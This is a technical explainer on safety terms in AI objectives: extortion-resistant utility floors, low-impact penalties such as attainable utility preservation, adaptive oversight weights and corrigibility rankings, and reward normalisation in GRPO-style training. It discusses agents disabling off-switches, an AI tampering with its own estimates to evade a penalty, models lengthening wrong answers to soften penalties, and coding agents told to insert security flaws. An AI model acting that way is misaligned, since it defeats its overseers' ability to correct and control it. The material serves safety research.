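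Armstrong proposes setting a floor so low that U is extremely unlikely to fall below it unless some AI deliberately causes this. The new utility function counts everything below the floor as equal to the floor. If the floor is −1,000, obeying is worth only 0.001. The extorter also has no reason to threaten anything worse than −1,000, because the friendly AI wouldn't regard such an outcome as worse. If the extorter carries out its threat, it should therefore do less damage.

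With this version, the AI has no incentive to limit how far below the floor an outcome falls, though it still has an incentive to get back above the floor. It will also accept gambles that risk extremely bad outcomes. Given a choice between −1,000 for certain and a coin toss between 0 and −10¹², it counts −10¹² as −1,000, so it values the coin toss at −500 and takes it.

Armstrong's second version keeps the original order of the outcomes below the floor but makes the floor the extorter's target. For example, it could squeeze all the values below −1,000 into the range between −999 and −998. The worst outcome on the new scale is then exactly −1,000, so the extorter would threaten that. However, an AI at −1,000 could raise its utility by making things slightly worse. Armstrong admits that the function is strange near the floor, but he expects the AI to avoid that region and thinks it would almost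 certainly not get there by accident.

He calls these changes crude hacks that reduce the impact of extortion without eliminating it. The floor is supposed to lie well below human extinction, so a threat to cause extinction would be as effective as before. The method also requires estimating how likely extreme outcomes are without extortion, which is hard. If a natural disaster could push U below the floor, the AI would do too little to prevent it.

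A commenter pointed out that the extorter could threaten to withhold gains instead, since U still has no upper limit. Capping U from above would prevent this, but Armstrong objected that it would also almost guarantee missing out on any utility above the cap. The extorter could also wait until U has risen to 10¹² and then threaten to bring it down to the floor. Someone replied that the AI should avoid growing past a vulnerable level until it can protect its gains.

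*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), suggests leaving the AI's original goal unchanged and adding a meaningless second goal to its utility function, in the hope that extorters will threaten the second goal instead. The AI might still give in to a threat, but an extorter who carried it out would destroy nothing of real value.

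## Setting the size of safety terms and training rewards

A cap on utility doesn't stop an agent from building a vast network of sensors to recount its paperclips. The designer can discourage this by subtracting a penalty for side effects:

U = u − μR.

Here u is the task utility, R measures the side effects, and μ is the positive weight on R. Suppose building the network raises the expected task utility by 0.0009 and R by 3. Then the agent does not build it if μ is above 0.0003.

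This threshold depends on the units of both terms. If the designer scores success as 1,000 instead of 1, the network gains 0.9 and μ has to exceed 0.3. If R measures energy in kilojoules instead of megajoules, the penalty becomes 3,000 and a μ of one-millionth is enough. A weight converts between two scales, so a designer can't tell whether it is large or small without fixing both. Carey and Everitt's penalty for disobeying a shutdown command was a weight of this kind.

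### The low-impact agent

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed this formula for powerful AIs with simple goals, such as making paperclips or filtering spam. Listing everything such an AI must not do would be hopeless, so they want to penalise it for changing the world at all. They measure change against a baseline world in which noise blocks the signal that would have switched the AI on.

Their first measure of impact describes the world by millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If v is one possible set of values for all of them, the penalty is

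R = max |P(v | on) − P(v | off)|,

where the maximum is over every possible v. An AI that steers the world towards one particular v gets a penalty close to 1. But the measure can miss a large change that leaves the future uncertain. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely values of v without the AI, and the AI replaces them with 1,000 completely different ones, also equally likely. No single probability has changed by more than 0.001, so the penalty is 0.001. Adding up the changes instead of taking the largest would catch this case.

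Another of their measures takes a large set of utility functions and sets the penalty to the largest change that activating the AI makes in the expected value of any of them. This brings back the problem of scale. If one function runs from 0 to 1,000 and the others from 0 to 1, the first will nearly always determine the penalty, so the designer would have to normalise the functions before comparing them.

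A third approach compares the two probability distributions as a whole. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of the difference between distributions, is infinite here because the AI is certainly on in one distribution and certainly off in the other. A penalty based on it would be infinite whatever the AI does, so no weight could make it useful.

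### Turning the dial

To set the weight μ, the designers could start with a value so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein consider this unsafe because the designers might lower the weight a million times without effect, and the next step might take the AI past useful work into dangerous behaviour.

There may also be no safe weight. Suppose the AI can do nothing, follow a modest plan or follow a drastic one. The table gives two sets of penalties for these options. The second set applies if people notice the modest plan, and the news that an AI acted affects research, economic policy and much else.

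| | Task utility | Penalty if nobody notices the modest plan | Penalty if people notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest plan | 0.5 | 1 | 6 |
| Drastic plan | 1 | 10 | 10 |

With the first set of penalties, the AI does nothing if μ is above 0.5, follows the modest plan if μ is between about 0.056 and 0.5, and follows the drastic plan below that. With the second set, it does nothing if μ is above 0.1 and follows the drastic plan if μ is below 0.1, so no weight makes it choose the modest plan.

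In general, a safe weight exists only if the modest plan yields more task utility per unit of penalty than the drastic one. If the drastic plan were worth 1,000 instead of 1, it would yield 100 per unit of penalty against at most 0.5 for the modest plan, and no weight would be safe even if nobody noticed the modest plan. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want u to have an upper limit that the AI can approach without much difficulty. They also want R to have no upper limit, a condition their first measure doesn't meet because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

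They therefore look for ways to get useful work out of the AI without lowering μ. The designers can exclude the AI's written answer from the penalty, which blocks its other routes of influence but doesn't make the answer itself safe. They can also divide a task between two AIs. Suppose an asteroid is approaching, and a laser needs an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate to deflect it. One AI computes x, and its objective counts only worlds in which the other AI is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so giving the correct x has little impact. The second AI computes y under the same arrangement. Both AIs are in fact on, so the laser gets both coordinates and hits. This method also relies on effective disbelief, and it fails if either AI can detect that the other is on.

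Armstrong and Levinstein also worry that the AI calculates R with its own probability estimates. If it modified the part of itself that makes those estimates, the penalty might no longer measure what the designers intended.

### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a penalty called attainable utility preservation (AUP), which needs no description of the world. Breaking a factory machine makes many goals harder to pursue, probably including the one the designers should have specified. AUP therefore penalizes the agent for changing its ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals, which the designer can generate at random.

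Let Q_i(s, a) be the most the agent could expect to get from auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

and the agent's reward is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s),

where R is now the task reward and λ is the weight. One choice for SCALE(s) is the total the agent could get from the auxiliary rewards if it did nothing, Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

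Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, worth 10 and 30 if the agent does nothing, and 6 and 28 if it breaks the machine. The penalty is 4 + 2 = 6 and the scale is 40, so breaking the machine lowers the agent's reward by λ × 6/40 = 0.15λ. If the designer multiplies both auxiliary rewards by 5, the penalty becomes 30 and the scale becomes 200, so the reduction is still 0.15λ.

The division doesn't remove every arbitrary choice:

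- Multiplying only the first auxiliary reward by 10 gives a penalty of 42 and a scale of 130, so the cost rises to λ × 0.32. The auxiliary rewards still need a common scale among themselves.
- Adding a constant that raises every Q by 100 leaves the penalty at 6 but raises the scale to 240, so the cost falls to λ × 0.025.

The second problem disappears if the designer instead sets SCALE to the penalty for some mild action, because a constant added to an auxiliary reward then cancels in both the penalty and SCALE. Turner and colleagues prove that positive affine transformations of the auxiliary rewards then leave the agent's overall reward unchanged. Neither choice of SCALE fixes the scale of the task reward R, so a designer who multiplies R by some positive number must multiply λ by the same number to preserve the agent's behaviour.

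Dividing by the total attainable utility gives λ a clear meaning when reaching the goal ends the episode, as it did in the experiments. The agent could then get nothing more from any auxiliary reward, so PENALTY equalled SCALE. Reaching the goal earned 1, so it was worth 1 − λ after the penalty. With λ above 1, the agent never finished its task, whichever auxiliary rewards the designers had drawn. If the goal had earned 10, the threshold would have been 10.

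### The gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds with 30 random auxiliary rewards and a λ of 0.67. The full method compares acting with doing nothing at each step, looks several steps ahead and penalises any change in attainable utility. It passed every test. The table lists the agents that failed each test. Relative reachability, an earlier method, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach.

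| Side effect to avoid | Agents that failed |
|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Ordinary agent |
| Bumping into a person | Ordinary agent |
| Disabling an off-switch | Ordinary agent; relative reachability; AUP with a one-step comparison, with the starting state as baseline, or with a penalty for decreases only |
| Rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back | Relative reachability; AUP compared with never having acted |
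| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | AUP with the starting state as baseline |

The off-switch results depend heavily on details other than λ. Avoiding shutdown increases what an agent can achieve, so penalizing only decreases doesn't discourage it. The one-step comparison fails for another reason. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the agent stays on, and later rewards shrink by a factor of 0.996 per step. Staying on forever is worth 250. If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so doing nothing is worth 249. The penalty for disabling the switch immediately is therefore only 1, even though an agent that never disabled it would get almost nothing.

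Turner and colleagues suggest that designers could lower the weight λ until the agent does something effective. Armstrong and Levinstein distrusted this kind of tuning, but it worked in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds because a wide range of weights let the agent finish its task without the side effect. Each gridworld had a few dozen states and one side effect, so the results are weak evidence that such a range exists elsewhere.

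### SafeLife

SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live, die and spread by simple rules. An agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns and can easily wreck others in the process. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* that AUP would need further research before anyone could apply it to large, changing environments like this one.

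Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, adapted it to use a single auxiliary reward. They trained a neural network to compress each view of the game into one number, which they used as the reward. The table compares the results with those of an agent trained by a standard method without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few fragile cells | 28% | Higher |
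| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns, more fragile cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

This version left out SCALE, so λ no longer had a threshold with a clear meaning, and Turner and colleagues chose its value by experiment. A final λ of 0.1 worked well, and 0.5 made the agent more cautious. At higher values, the agent stopped moving.

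They also raised λ gradually, from 0.001 to 0.1, because an agent that faces a heavy penalty before it has learned the task may learn to do nothing. The gradual increase affects what the agent learns along the way, but the final λ determines what it has an incentive to do, so an agent that planned perfectly would need only the final value.

The results are encouraging about the penalty, but how it works remains unclear. More auxiliary rewards had helped in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife four or eight did worse than one. Turner and colleagues also tested the agents in their training environments, except in one set of runs where every episode used a new environment.

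### Adjusting the weight during use

A later design dispenses with choosing λ in advance. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary rewards with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default action. The designer chooses a tolerable rate of violations, α, and the program updates the weight after each action:

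λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(ℓ(t) − α),

where ℓ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. If α and η are both 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a safe action lowers it by 0.01. The two balance when one action in ten is a violation.

Overman and Bayati drop the SCALE term because the updates make it unnecessary. Their theorem limits the average rate of violations after t + 1 actions to

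α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1),

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight large enough to make the agent always choose the default. Suppose λ₀ is 0, η is 0.1 and λ̄ is 2. The second term is then 0.21 after 100 actions and 0.0021 after 10,000. If somebody multiplies the agent's task scores by 10, λ̄ becomes 20 and the term is about ten times larger at each point. The long-run target is still α, so here the scale affects only how quickly the weight adjusts. The agent may commit many more violations in the meantime.

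One test of the method used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures with labels for unethical actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. In one game, violations fell from 21.5% without a penalty to 10.9% with a target of 10%, while the average reward fell from 54 to 49. With a target of 5%, violations fell to 6.2% and the reward to 39.5. The method also kept violations near the target when a coding agent was instructed to insert security flaws.

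The weight rises only after something has gone wrong, so the method suits frequent, minor violations. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suitable for rare catastrophes. It also needs a default action that is always safe and a reliable report of each violation. Under the basic rule, a long run of safe actions can push λ below zero, which would reward the agent for departing from the default. In the coding test, Overman and Bayati kept λ from falling below zero.

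### How large a weight makes one term always win

A designer may not want any exchange rate between safety and the task. Suppose the total is wH + L, and a better H should win however much L the agent gives up for it. The hardest case is a choice between two options that differ in H by the smallest possible amount, g, and in L by the largest possible amount, D, in the opposite direction. The better H wins if

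wg > D, or w > D/g.

If L is unbounded, D is infinite and no weight is large enough. No weight is large enough either if differences in H can be arbitrarily small, because g is then zero. A weighted sum can therefore enforce a strict ranking only if the lower-ranked term, L, is bounded and the higher-ranked term, H, changes in steps of some minimum size.

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, published in 2026, ranks five terms in this way. Its basic model is a single round in which an assistant can wait for a human's approval, act without it or switch itself off. In order of priority, the terms are:

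1. Deference: 1 for waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without it or switching off.
2. Switch access: minus the change in the predicted chance that the off-switch works.
3. Truthfulness: 1 if every message is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a version of AUP between −1 and 0, for an agent that is unsure what state the world is in.
5. The task: a utility between −B and B.

If the weights are α₁ to α₅ and c is the smallest penalty for any impact at all, the paper requires

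α₄ > 2Bα₅/c,

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅,

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅.

Each condition is an instance of w > D/g. The task term can vary by 2B and the impact penalty by at least c, which gives the first condition. A lie changes the truthfulness term by 2, and the two terms below it can vary by a total of α₄ + 2Bα₅. Dividing that total by 2 gives the second condition. If B = 10, c = 0.01 and α₅ = 1, then α₄ must exceed 2,000. The designer could set the five weights, from deference down to the task, to 25,000, 12,000, 11,000, 10,000 and 1.

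The conditions set no minimum gap for the switch term. With these weights, a 0.001 drop in the chance that the switch works subtracts 12 from the total, while the task can add up to 20. The theorem avoids this problem because the best move in its game is to wait, which leaves the switch alone. It doesn't guarantee that switch access outranks the task wherever the two conflict.

### What the ranking requires

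A drawback of a strict ranking is that the agent should turn down any amount of task utility, up to the limit, to avoid the smallest impact that counts. For cases where impacts can be tiny, Nayebi suggests rounding the penalty up to the next multiple of some fixed step, which makes even a trivial impact count as a full step. He also suggests ignoring impacts below a threshold. This is more practical, but an impact just above the threshold would still have a tiny penalty, so the threshold doesn't create the minimum step that the ranking needs.

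The estimates of each term must also be very accurate. The paper proves that the chance of failure is at most Cε, where ε combines errors in planning with four times the largest error in the estimated total, and C depends on how far the weights exceed their minimums. For the weights above, C is about 0.0126. Even with perfect planning, keeping this limit below 5% requires the total to be accurate to within about 1. An error of just 0.0001 in the low-impact term would change the total by 1, because that term's weight is 10,000. Multiplying all the weights by 1,000 wouldn't help, since the error in the total would grow by the same factor. Cε is only an upper limit, so the real chance of failure could be far lower.

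Nayebi extends the result to agents that act repeatedly and create other agents. This version assumes that each safety margin exceeds 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights (with the task's weight multiplied by B), where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. The four safety weights are each at least α₄, so the sum is more than 4α₄. The smallest margin is less than cα₄, so the assumption can hold only if γ/(1 − γ) is less than c/8. Since c is at most 1, γ must be below 1/9. A reward two steps away would then count for less than 1.3% of its value, so the guarantee covers only agents that hardly plan ahead.

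The ranking also doesn't by itself escape the paper's proof that no single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements, because the weighted total is still one number. The agent is protected in the single-round game because none of its moves can overwrite that number.

The 2025 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* describes the framework as implementable and suggests a way to measure each term in language models, such as using the probability of a stop token to measure deference. The 2026 version says the results are not a ready-made solution for current models. Both versions are theoretical, so how well the terms can be estimated remains an open question.

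### Subtracting a prompt's average reward

Companies train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program or another model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If π(y) is the probability of answer y and r(y) its reward, the expected update for a prompt is

Σ π(y) · r(y) · ∇log π(y),

where ∇ gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters.

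Most algorithms subtract a baseline b from the reward, often the average reward for the prompt. This changes the expected update by −b times

Σ π(y) · ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. An offset for each prompt therefore doesn't change the average update, just as an offset in the X-worlds changed nothing for an agent that couldn't influence X. It makes the updates less noisy, so the model learns faster, but it doesn't change what training rewards. If the average is over G answers, including the one being scored, the expected update is multiplied by (G − 1)/G, which is the same for every prompt.

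### Dividing by the standard deviation

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. This is the variance normalisation that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend for moral theories, applied to prompts.

If an answer passes or fails, and the model passes with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The table gives the resulting multiplier relative to the multiplier for a prompt the model solves half the time.

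| Chance of passing | Standard deviation | Relative multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 5.0 |

Very easy prompts get the same boost as very hard ones, so 95% has the same multiplier as 5%.

These figures assume large groups. With eight answers per prompt, a model that passes 5% of the time fails all eight about two thirds of the time, and the reward then produces no update. When a group contains a pass, its standard deviation is usually higher than 0.22. Averaged over all groups of eight, dividing by the standard deviation increases the hard prompt's update relative to the 50% prompt's by a factor of only about 1.3.

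Multiplying a prompt's reward by 2.3 has the same effect on the expected update as showing the prompt 2.3 times as often, which is another example of the equivalence between utilities and probabilities. For a single prompt, a higher chance of passing is better with or without the rescaling, so only the speed of learning changes. But all prompts share the model's parameters, so improving performance on one can worsen it on another. When that happens, the rescaling can change the model's incentives.

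With large groups, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards makes training maximise the average of 2 arcsin(√p) instead of the average of p, the chance of passing a prompt, because the slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Suppose a change to the model would raise its chance of passing a hard prompt from 5% to 10% and lower its chance on another from 50% to 44%. The average chance of passing falls from 27.5% to 27%, so training without the division discourages the change. With the division, training encourages it, because 2 arcsin(√p) rises by 0.19 on the hard prompt and falls by only 0.12 on the other.

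Dividing by the standard deviation can also change the strength of a safety term, even for a single prompt. GRPO usually subtracts a fixed-weight penalty for moving too far from the original model. When a prompt's rewards have a small standard deviation, the division enlarges the reward but not the penalty, so the penalty counts for less.

### The criticism of GRPO

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Zichen Liu and colleagues argued that dividing by the standard deviation biases training towards very easy or very hard prompts. They also criticised GRPO for dividing each answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) then receives a tenth of the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 100. This gives the model an incentive to make wrong answers longer, since doing so softens the penalty.

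Their version, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. It stopped wrong answers from growing ever longer and kept the model's mathematical performance about the same. Their full training recipe brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for secondary school students. This was a leading result for a model of that size at the time. The main comparison removed both divisions together, so the shorter wrong answers are better evidence about dividing by length than about dividing by the standard deviation.

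### Normalising several rewards

A model may have separate rewards for correctness, format and safety. The usual procedure adds them and then normalises the total. *GDPO* (2026), by Shih-Yang Liu and colleagues, points out that this can hide differences between answers. Suppose two answers are scored on two pass/fail tests, and the first answer fails both. The totals are 0 and 1 if the second answer passes one test, and 0 and 2 if it passes both. After normalisation, both pairs become −1 and 1, so passing both tests gets no more reward than passing one.

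GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, which gives −1 and 1 in the first case and −2 and 2 in the second. A further normalisation over the whole batch of prompts keeps the size of the updates steady. GDPO did better than GRPO in tests on tool use, mathematics and coding. The tests used rewards for qualities such as correctness, format and length, so they provide no direct evidence about safety rewards.

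Normalising rewards separately stops a safety reward from becoming negligible just because its units are small. Suppose a task score has a standard deviation of 20 in a group of answers, and passing a safety check adds 1. If the trainer adds the two rewards before normalising, failing the check lowers the normalised reward by about 0.05. If the trainer normalises each reward before adding them, failing lowers the total by at least 2, because the standard deviation of a pass/fail reward is never more than 0.5.

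However, the penalty for failing depends on how often the model fails. In a group of 16 answers, an unsafe answer scores 2 lower than a safe one if half of the answers are unsafe, and about 4.1 lower if it is the only unsafe one. If all 16 are unsafe, the safety reward has no effect. How much safety counts relative to the task therefore varies from prompt to prompt and shifts during training, even if the designer never changes the weights. In DReST, by contrast, the divisor doesn't change as the agent improves.

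The rule w > D/g gives a safety weight large enough to score every safe answer in a group above every unsafe one. The normalised task scores of G answers differ by at most D = √(2G), and the normalised safety scores for a pass and a fail differ by at least g = 2, so a weight above √(2G)/2 is enough, or about 2.83 for 16 answers. This ranking covers only the answers the model wrote for one prompt. The trained model may still give unsafe answers, because each update changes its probabilities only slightly and also affects its answers to other prompts.
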